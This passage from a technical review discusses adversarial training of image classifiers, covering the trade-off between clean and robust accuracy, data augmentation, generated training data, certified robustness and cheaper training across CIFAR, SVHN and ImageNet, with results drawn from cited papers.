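These accuracies are all empirical, so a stronger attack could still lower them. A certified classifier comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change a given prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct way to get one, which is to design the network so that its output is guaranteed to change no faster than its input. The gap between the two highest class scores then gives a radius within which the label cannot change.

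Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained such networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total compute constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. More compute without more data helped much less. They report that the trend continues when they add images from a diffusion model.

Their budget was an l2 length of 36/255, about 0.14, far smaller than the 1.74 that an l-infinity attacker can reach at 8/255. The 5 points therefore can't serve as a forecast for adversarial training. Going from 1 million to 20 million EDM images, more than four doublings, added 3.4 points to the WRN-28-10, or less than a point per doubling. A logarithmic trend also can't continue indefinitely, and the curve had already begun to flatten on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits.

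### Signs of poor images, wrong labels and wasted compute

The clearest sign of poor generated images is that robust accuracy on held-out images still drops late in training. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained without weight averaging, the DDPM images stopped robust overfitting, but the BigGAN and VDVAE images did not. Another sign is that robust accuracy falls as soon as generated images make up most of the batch. FID on the filtered set and the nearest-neighbour test are checks that take little compute and can be run before training. The inception score, another common measure of image quality, is less reliable. BigGAN's images had a higher inception score than the DDPM's (9.73 to 9.41) but added only a quarter as much robustness.

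The labelling classifier for CIFAR-10 was wrong on 4.3 percent of test images. At that rate, a million generated images would include 43,000 wrong labels, almost as many as there are real training images. Filtering by score should remove many of them, but not those the classifier assigned with high confidence. The problem is greater on CIFAR-100, where the labelling classifier was only 79.98 percent accurate. The damage tends to show up first in classes that look alike, so it helps to compare clean accuracy by class with that of a network trained only on real images. Checking 200 generated images by eye is also quick, and is enough to estimate an error rate of 5 percent to within about 3 percentage points.

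One adversarial training step with a 10-step attack and TRADES takes as much compute as about 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary step. The attack accounts for 21 of the 27. A run of 2,400 epochs is also 12 times as long as the standard baseline's 200. By the scaling study's formula for compute, the WRN-94-16 took about 40 times the compute of the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, and its robust accuracy was 6.4 points higher.

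Larger image sets also need more storage. Uncompressed, 1 million CIFAR-10 images take up 3 GB, 50 million take up 154 GB, and 300 million take up more than 900 GB. If the training loss has levelled off and a larger image set no longer improves held-out robustness, the network is probably too small to use the extra images, and a larger network is a better use of the remaining budget. If training loss keeps falling while held-out robustness stalls or drops, the images are what limits robustness, and improving the generator should come before enlarging the network.

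## Managing the trade-off with clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the network, the data and the settings. Larger networks and more training images tend to improve both clean and robust accuracy. Changing the TRADES weight β or the strength of augmentation mostly raises one and lowers the other, so it makes sense to choose the network and data first, then adjust these two settings to balance clean and robust accuracy.

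### One augmentation on six networks

The same augmentation can raise both clean and robust accuracy in one network and lower clean accuracy in another. Rebuffi and colleagues replaced pad-and-crop with CutMix when training six networks on CIFAR-10, using weight averaging throughout.

| Network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Change | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
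| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | −2.55 | 50.52% | 52.28% | +1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | −1.33 | 52.52% | 54.80% | +2.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | +1.77 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | +1.29 | 55.13% | 58.09% | +2.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | +2.00 | 55.69% | 59.25% | +3.56 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | +1.23 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |

The ResNet-18 row can be converted into counts of the 10,000 test images. With pad-and-crop, the network labels 8,312 unmodified images correctly, and 5,052 of them remain correct under attack. With CutMix, it labels 8,057 correctly, and 5,228 remain correct under attack. The number of images it labels correctly only without an attack falls by 431, from 3,260 to 2,829. In net terms, 176 of these became robust and 255 are now wrong even without an attack.

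Capacity is a plausible reason why clean accuracy falls on the two smallest networks and rises on the others. But among the four Wide ResNets, the gain in clean accuracy shows no trend with size, although the largest has seven times as many weights as the smallest. Rebuffi and colleagues also report 85.29 percent clean accuracy for the WRN-70-16 baseline, 0.7 points lower than in this comparison, so some of the variation is noise or a difference in setup.

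Data augmentation doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy, even on a small network. When Li and Spratling tuned CutMix for the PreAct ResNet-18, it left the network's clean accuracy unchanged.

### A distribution in which the goals conflict

Some researchers argue that part of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95 percent of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number $\eta$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. With 3,072 weak features and $\eta = 0.054$, a single one barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9 percent of the time.

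An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, about 0.108, can move the mean of every weak feature from $+\eta$ to $-\eta$, so that all of them point to the wrong class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the same budget can't reverse it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

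For $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent clean accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 while the weak features point to −1. Such an input can be an unmodified example of class −1 with a misleading strong feature (5 percent of that class) or an attacked example of class +1 with a correct strong feature (95 percent of that class). The two kinds of input look the same, so the classifier has to give both the same label, however much training data it has. For every unmodified example it gets right by choosing −1, it gets 19 attacked ones wrong.

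The argument depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong and on the attacker being able to make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization (2018)* objects that such an attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the other class by about 65 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1. The attacked example has in effect changed class, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

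Something similar happens to the minority of CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues classed as invalid after an attack. Robustness at 8/255 does conflict with clean accuracy on those images, but this isn't evidence that the two conflict on the rest.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that robustness does not inherently require a loss of clean accuracy. They measured the l-infinity distance between images of different classes in four datasets. For the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, the largest difference in any pixel value was 0.212, or 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Attacks of 8 steps on both images could bring them only 16 steps closer. Relative to its attack budget, SVHN had the smallest separation of the four datasets, at 24 steps, after Yang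 and colleagues excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

For classes this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier provably exists. It measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An attacked picture of a dog is at most 8 steps from the dog class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

Constructing this classifier requires every image that belongs to each class, including those outside the training set. If distances are measured only to training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can mislabel new images even before an attack. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists for well-separated data, but not how to learn it.

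The measured distances also don't rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe. If 50,000 examples were drawn from their distribution, with 3,072 weak features each, noise alone would make even the closest pair from opposite classes differ by about 3.8 in some feature, which is 35 times the attacker's budget. These examples would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though the conflict is proven for their distribution.

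The training results are better evidence for Yang and colleagues' view. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84 percent clean accuracy on the training images and about 93 percent robust accuracy under 10-step PGD. On the test images, clean accuracy was 83.51 percent and robust accuracy was 43.51 percent. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so most of the lost accuracy came from a failure to generalize.

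### How a correct example can raise clean error

Limited data can cause the trade-off even when a single predictor is perfectly accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression with no errors in the labels. Their learner picks the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data exactly.

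Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + x_3$, the only training input is (0, 0, 1), and the learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data. It gets the third weight right and sets the first two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 2, forces the first two weights to sum to 2, so the learner sets each to 1. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 2, but the second has moved from its correct value of 0 to 1.

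Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 10, the average squared error was $1 \times 2^2 = 4$ before the addition and is $1 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 1^2 = 11$ after it. If both variances are 1, the error falls from 4 to 2. In general, the correct example does harm when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2),$$

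where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the true weights and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the variances. The harm disappears once the training inputs cover all directions, because the learner then has nothing left to guess.

Robust self-training, the pseudo-label method that Carmon and colleagues used with extra photographs, uses unlabelled inputs to correct the guess. In the linear setting, it looks for a predictor that satisfies the robustness constraints and stays as close as possible to an ordinary predictor on those inputs. In the example, the first two weights still have to sum to 2, but changes to the second are now penalised ten times as heavily. The weights become about 1.82 and 0.18, and the error falls from 4 to 0.36.

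Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary predictor it starts from, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes perfect labels, perturbations that never change the correct answer, and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, where none of these assumptions holds exactly, using a WRN-28-10, 500,000 extra photographs and a 20-step attack.

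| Training | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy with either loss. Adversarial training was still less accurate than ordinary training on unmodified images, but the gap narrowed from 7.9 points without the photographs to 4.6 points when both methods used them.

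Both the extra photographs and their predicted labels matter. Another method in the comparison used the photographs without predicted labels, penalising only changes in the model's predictions on them. Its clean accuracy was 83.2 percent, lower than that of TRADES with no extra data.

### When more data can hurt

Two theoretical papers show that extra data doesn't always reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by robust training. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies how much higher a robust model's clean loss is than an ordinary model's. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the robust model's clean loss alone. Both find that the effect of extra data depends on whether the attacker's budget is larger than the signal, which is the average difference the label makes to a feature.

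In the Gaussian model with a linear loss, the robust learner estimates each feature's signal from the training set. If the estimate exceeds the perturbation budget, the learner gives the feature full weight. Otherwise it gives the feature zero weight, because an attacker could cancel the signal. For a signal of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 and a budget of 1.2, a learner with four examples keeps the feature in 42 percent of training sets because its estimate is noisy. With 400 examples, it keeps the feature in only 2 percent. More data leads the learner to the robust solution, which here means ignoring a feature that is useful on unmodified data. With a budget of 0.8, the same increase in data raises the chance of keeping the feature from 58 to 98 percent.

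Min and colleagues also state that when the budget is slightly below the signal, the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. The rule above doesn't produce that rise, because below the signal more data only makes the learner more likely to keep the feature with the right sign. The results for large budgets are therefore safer to rely on. Min and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple two-dimensional problem in which they count errors instead of using a linear loss.

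Experiments on images give mixed evidence about whether more data helps, but on CIFAR-10 it mostly does. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when the set was large. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the labelled training set grew. Extra photographs and good generated images have also raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a budget of 8/255 doesn't seem large enough for the harm from more data to outweigh the benefit.

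### What each control buys

The TRADES weight β controls the trade-off most directly. Yang and colleagues measured its effect with a 10-step PGD attack. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes, they used a perturbation budget of 0.005 instead of 0.031.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
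| 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
| 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 1 to 3 improved both clean and robust accuracy, and going from 3 to 6 raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. On Restricted ImageNet, the second increase lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy, even though it made the network's output about half as sensitive to perturbations. A smoother output therefore does not guarantee higher robust accuracy.

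The best β also depends on the network's capacity. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered a small network's robust accuracy from 96.66 to 93.68 percent and its clean accuracy from 98.96 to 97.54 percent, while a larger network gained slightly on both. A sweep over 1, 3 and 6 is a reasonable start, but the sweep needs repeating if the network changes. Strong augmentation uses the same capacity, so a lower β is worth testing after adding it.

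Better regularization can make a high β unnecessary. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With dropout and β at 3, their CIFAR-10 network had 86.43 percent clean and 49.01 percent robust accuracy, both higher than with β at 6 and no dropout. In plain adversarial training, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. All these figures come from a weak attack, so anyone considering dropout should first confirm the gain with AutoAttack.

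Stronger augmentation trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy only in the middle phase of hardness, and the loss can exceed the gain. On the PreAct ResNet-18, going from the weak to the strong variant of IDBH raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point. More variety at the same strength usually raises both, so it's better to try that first.

Larger networks and extra data take more compute, but they improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. With CutMix, going from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-28-10 raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points and robust accuracy by 5.2. Adding good generated images also raises both.

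With this approach, Huang and colleagues' best vision transformer had reached 95.13 percent clean accuracy and 72.03 percent robust accuracy by 2026. Its clean accuracy is about the same as the 95.2 percent of the ordinary WRN-28-10 in the self-training experiments. The trade-off may still exist, because an ordinary transformer trained on the same images would probably do better on unmodified images.

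Changing the loss can still trade clean accuracy for robustness. IKL, which modifies the divergence term in TRADES, raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images by 0.44 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.28. Matching the diffusion model's features raised both, so adding information to training again worked better than reweighting the loss.

### Choosing between models

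Plotting each candidate's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy makes the choice easier. Each point should preferably be an average over several seeds, measured on held-out images with the same strong attack. Any model that is worse than another on both measures can be ruled out. For example, if only the two ResNets fit the available hardware, both ResNet-18 versions can be ruled out because the ResNet-34 with CutMix is better on both measures, which leaves the two ResNet-34 versions. If the hardware can run a WRN-28-10, the CutMix version beats all of them.

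To choose among the remaining models, one needs an estimate of how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker as strong as the one in the test, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

A change that loses $a$ points of clean accuracy and gains $b$ points of robust accuracy pays off when $q$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$.

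| Change | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix on ResNet-18 | 2.55 | 1.76 | 59% |
| CutMix on ResNet-34 | 1.33 | 2.28 | 37% |
| β from 3 to 6, CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 36% |
| IDBH from weak to strong | 1.02 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 7.9 | 45.0 | 15% |
| The same, with 500,000 photographs | 4.6 | 58.2 | 7% |

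The rows use different attacks, so small differences between them mean little. But the first robust model clearly offers a much better trade-off than later refinements that reduce clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that most deployed systems see far more ordinary inputs than attacks. Few applications face attacks on a third of their inputs, so by this measure the first four changes would rarely be worth making.

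If an error under attack does $k$ times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes $a/(a+kb)$. For CutMix on the ResNet-18, it falls from 59 percent to 13 percent when $k$ is 10 and to 1.4 percent when $k$ is 100. One could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same plot for an image spam filter and a system that controls access to a building.

The measured trade-off also depends on the perturbation budget used in the test. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the self-distillation method ADR left a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 unchanged, but raised its robust accuracy at 2/255 by 1.3 points and its clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Someone who expects only small perturbations would miss that robustness gain by testing only at 8/255. Averages over all classes can also hide a loss in a rare class, so it is worth comparing clean and robust accuracy class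 by class before accepting a trade-off.

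## Adapting the procedure to other datasets, architectures and compute budgets

The steps used on CIFAR-10 of augmenting, attacking, stopping early and testing with AutoAttack carry over to other datasets, but the choice and strength of the transformations often have to change. Mirroring helps with pictures of animals but not with house numbers, and heavy augmentation lowered the robustness of vision transformers on ImageNet. When compute is limited, a separate question is whether every training image has to be attacked.

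### House numbers

CutMix and IDBH seem to give conflicting results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced pad-and-crop with CutMix, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose only from 56.83 to 57.32 percent. Li and Spratling report that IDBH, which combines flips, crops, colour or shape changes and erasing, raised the robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 47.48 to 54.56 percent.

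Much of the difference may come from the baselines. Li and Spratling compared IDBH with no augmentation, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues started from pad-and-crop with weight averaging. Flips and crops alone added 11.4 points on CIFAR-10, so simple crops might account for a large part of the 7.1-point gain on SVHN. Li and Spratling's comparison with regularization methods is better evidence for IDBH, which beat the strongest of them by 2.7 points (that method reached 51.90 percent). IDBH also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy ended at 54.09 percent, while the baseline's fell to 40.86 percent.

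CutMix also suits this dataset poorly because, as Rebuffi and colleagues point out, the images contain several digits. The label refers to the central digit, but other digits of the same house number often appear beside it. Suppose CutMix replaces the right quarter of an image labelled 3 with the right quarter of an image labelled 7, and that quarter shows a 1. The result shows a 3 next to a 1, but its label is 75 percent 3 and 25 percent 7. Erasing part of an image can hide a digit but never adds a competing one. CutMix still raised clean accuracy from 92.87 to 94.52 percent, so the mixed labels did no overall harm.

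Li and Spratling searched for IDBH's settings again on SVHN, and most of them changed:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, strong variant | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | half of the images | none |
| Cropshift strength | 1 to 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Colour and shape | mostly colour, rotation up to 10° | mostly shape, rotation up to 30° |
| Random Erasing, every image | 2 to 33% of the area | 2 to 50% of the area |

Dropping flips makes sense because a mirrored digit usually isn't a valid digit. To keep training stable, Li and Spratling also lowered the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and the attack's step size from 2/255 to 1/255, and increased the perturbation budget from 0 to 8/255 over the first five epochs.

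### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

CutMix transfers better to CIFAR-100 and to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. Rebuffi and colleagues used the same random window sizes on every dataset, so they got these gains without retuning CutMix. Li and Spratling have no CIFAR-100 result.

| Dataset | Network | Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | pad-and-crop to CutMix | 59.05% to 62.97% | 28.75% to 30.50% |
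| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | pad-and-crop to CutMix | 59.65% to 65.76% | 30.62% to 33.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | pad-and-crop to CutMix | 53.27% to 53.69% | 21.83% to 23.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct ResNet-18 | flips and pad-and-crop to IDBH | 46.94% to 50.91% | 20.19% to 21.29% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 percent relative to the baselines here, compared with 5.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The gains in percentage points were smaller than the 3.06 points on CIFAR-10 because the baselines were much lower.

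The choice of robustness test matters more with 100 classes than with 10. On CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues' usual combination of attacks agreed with AutoAttack to about a tenth of a point. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies of 29.80 and 32.43 percent for the two CutMix networks, 0.7 and 0.8 points lower than the values in the table. A one-point gain on a dataset like this could therefore disappear if the baseline and the candidate are evaluated with different tests.

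For Tiny ImageNet, Li and Spratling lacked the compute for a new search, so they reused the settings they had found for the same network on CIFAR-10. They also replaced AutoAttack with a 50-step adaptive PGD attack with five restarts. The reused settings were probably too mild, because robust accuracy still fell from 21.29 percent at the best checkpoint to 19.22 percent at the end of training.

Image size is one likely reason. When Cropshift removes five rows and five columns, it leaves 71 percent of a 32 by 32 image but 85 percent of a 64 by 64 one. The 4 pixels of padding in pad-and-crop also matter less in a larger image. It therefore makes sense to convert a setting given in pixels to a share of the image before copying it.

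### Light or heavy augmentation for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them as a sequence, and uses attention to combine information across them. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so ordinary training compensates with heavy augmentation, typically MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing together.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that the heavy augmentation recipe works badly in adversarial training. They used XCiT, a type of vision transformer, and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet. A small XCiT trained with the heavy recipe had 28.70 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while a ResNet-50 that another group trained without heavy augmentation had 35.51 percent. In ordinary training, the XCiT had higher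 clean accuracy than the ResNet-50, 82.0 percent compared with 76.0 percent.

To find the cause, they trained an even smaller XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes with all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations. Every run also used flips, random resizing and mild colour changes. Adding nothing else or only Random Erasing gave the best robust accuracy, 3.84 points above the full heavy recipe. The most robust models also had the highest clean accuracy. This comparison used only the first attack of AutoAttack, so it is more reliable evidence for the large gap between light and heavy augmentation than for small differences between combinations.

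The final light recipe also increases the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On the full ImageNet dataset, it raised the small XCiT's robust accuracy by 13.1 points, to about 41.8 percent. That gain reflects all three changes, so the 3.84 points are a better estimate of the effect of augmentation alone. The most robust model in the study reached 47.60 percent robust accuracy and 73.76 percent clean accuracy.

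Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already regularizes the network so strongly that heavy augmentation makes the task too hard. This matches the underfitting that Li and Spratling saw in small networks. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that, throughout training, the short attacks used in large-scale training were more effective against the transformer with the light recipe than with the heavy one. A network that trains on stronger attacks should end up more robust.

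Their advice conflicts with the good results for CutMix on CIFAR-10 and with earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who recommended stronger augmentation for transformers. Several differences could explain this:

- Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation's intensity gradually. AROID's learned policies also became harder as training went on. Heavy augmentation may therefore do most of its damage early, before the network has learned the basic task.
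- Augmentation helps most when training is long enough for robust overfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under FGSM, which leaves less overfitting to prevent. ImageNet also has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10.
- A network that starts from pretrained weights has already learned useful features and may cope with harder images sooner. The sixteen-way comparison didn't test this.
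- Attention itself is a less convincing explanation. The light recipe also worked better for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so heavy augmentation isn't harmful only to transformers.

The light recipe is therefore the better starting point for ImageNet. Random Erasing is the first addition to try, since it did not reduce robustness in the comparison. A heavier recipe is worth trying if training starts from pretrained weights or if robust accuracy on held-out images drops late in training. In either case, its strength should increase gradually.

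A robust ImageNet model can also serve as the starting point for a smaller dataset. Debenedetti and colleagues fine-tuned their models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of higher-resolution photographs. Models pretrained with the light recipe had up to 5.5 points higher robust accuracy than those pretrained with the heavy one, so the choice of augmentation during pretraining still matters after fine-tuning.

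### Data volume in large pretrained models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None of its attacks is l-infinity bounded, so it does not show whether pretraining on billions of images provides l-infinity robustness without adversarial training. The attacks use random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, two kinds of geometric masks, altered objects, standard image corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renditions. The attacker has no access to gradients and no limit on the size of the change.

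They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Considering the amount of data alone, ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A fit that includes both factors gives

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

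with the success rate in percent. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images then lowers the success rate by only about 2 points, whereas the fit without model size would predict 13.5. Making the model ten times as large lowers it by 12.5 points. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the formula describes this collection and doesn't show what would happen if someone changed only the data.

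Data quality may matter more than quantity. The most robust model, the largest DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3 percent after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models came close with about 155 times as many images. These models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Among CLIP models of the same architecture, those trained on more data were nearly always more robust.

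These findings follow the same trend as the CIFAR-10 scaling study, where better generated images allowed higher robustness. However, they include no figures for l-infinity robustness and don't justify skipping adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks. The closest l-infinity evidence they cite is *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which reports that larger models generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

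In one fine-tuning experiment, ResNet-50 models trained on images partly covered by geometric masks were robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another, so a pretrained model needs its own l-infinity test.

### Unequal class sizes

Most results in this field come from datasets with the same number of images per class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 5,000 training images and the smallest has 100. If class sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next, as is common, about 14,000 images remain.

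The loss needs attention before the augmentation does. Ordinary cross-entropy encourages a network to predict the common classes. Balanced softmax counteracts this by weighting each class by its number of training images $n_i$:

$$L = -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $y$ the correct class. Suppose the 5,000-image class and the 100-image class have equal logits. In a two-class problem, the formula gives the rare class a probability of only 2 percent during training. For an image of the rare class, the network must raise that logit by ln 50 ≈ 3.9 just to reach 50 percent. At test time the network uses its logits without the weights, so the rare class keeps the advantage it gained.

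| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary adversarial training | 49.35% | 25.76% | 24.23% |
| ResNet-18 | with balanced softmax | 68.89% | 31.78% | 26.97% |
| ResNet-18 | with balanced softmax and RandAugment | 70.86% | 34.24% | 33.44% |
| WRN-34-10 | ordinary adversarial training | 59.21% | 27.07% | 24.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | with balanced softmax | 73.19% | 32.80% | 26.45% |
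| WRN-34-10 | with balanced softmax and AutoAugment | 75.17% | 37.15% | 35.11% |

On both networks, the new loss added about 6 points of robust accuracy, and augmentation added another 2.5 on the ResNet-18 and 4.4 on the WRN-34-10. The paper's headline gain of 6.66 points is the difference between the last row and RoBal, an earlier and more complex method for unbalanced data, so it isn't the effect of augmentation alone.

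Without weight averaging, all seven augmentations that Yue and colleagues tried improved the ResNet-18's best checkpoint by 0.7 to 2.5 points. RandAugment helped most, while MixUp, Cutout and CutMix lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. RandAugment also helped when the largest class had 10, 20 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. Most of the improvement in robustness was in the rarer classes.

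Li and Spratling improved the best checkpoint on balanced CIFAR-10 with augmentation alone, so Yue and colleagues draw too strong a contrast when they say that augmentation alone helps here but not on balanced data. The benefit here could also come from having only about 14,000 images rather than from their uneven distribution. A balanced training set of the same size would be the right control, but the main experiments don't include one.

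Much of the gain comes from using a variety of operations. When Yue and colleagues restricted RandAugment to a single operation, only contrast changes improved robustness, but robustness rose steadily as the pool of operations grew. Solarize, automatic contrast and histogram equalization each reduced robustness when used alone, yet adding all three to the other eleven operations raised robust accuracy from 32.12 to 34.24 percent.

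The result for Solarize qualifies the earlier advice to remove it along with Invert and Posterize. Yue and colleagues' list did not include Invert, the most harmful of the three. On a small or unbalanced dataset, practitioners should still leave out Invert but test whether Solarize adds useful variety.

Yue and colleagues found that the learning rate schedule in RoBal's published code masked robust overfitting. It reduced the learning rate to about 10^-26 by the last epoch, so the network practically stopped changing. With the schedule described in RoBal's paper, robust accuracy fell as usual. A flat robust accuracy curve on a new dataset is therefore a reason to check the learning rate before ruling out overfitting.

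### Attacking only part of each batch

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, reduce the cost of adversarial training by attacking only 20 to 30 percent of the images. Their method, AGAT, uses augmentation to choose which ones. One training step works as follows:

1. Make an augmented copy of each image with IDBH, and run the network on both versions.
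2. Give each image $x_i$ with augmented copy $T_i(x_i)$ the score
$$s_i = \frac{\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_\theta(T_i(x_i))\|_2}{\|x_i-T_i(x_i)\|_2+\eta},$$
where $f_\theta$ gives the logits and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. Attack the images with the highest scores using PGD. At 20 percent, this means 26 images in a batch of 128.
4. Update the weights on the attacked images together with the remaining images, which stay unmodified.

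A high score means that the logits changed a lot relative to the image. If augmentation changes one image by 10 and its logits by 3, the score is about 0.3. If it changes another image by 20 and its logits by 4, the score is about 0.2, so AGAT would attack the first image before the second. AGAT uses the augmented copies only to compute the scores and trains the network on the original images.

The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over three runs. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. The model is a small convolutional network for MNIST and a PreAct ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

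| Dataset | All images attacked | Random 20% | AGAT, 20% | AGAT, 30% | Training time, all | Training time, AGAT 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 93.52% | 93.74% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 38.49% | 37.85% | 18.7 min | 16.1 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 18.27% | 18.74% | 36.6 min | 16.0 min |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 12.90% | 13.70% | 230.2 min | 114.0 min |

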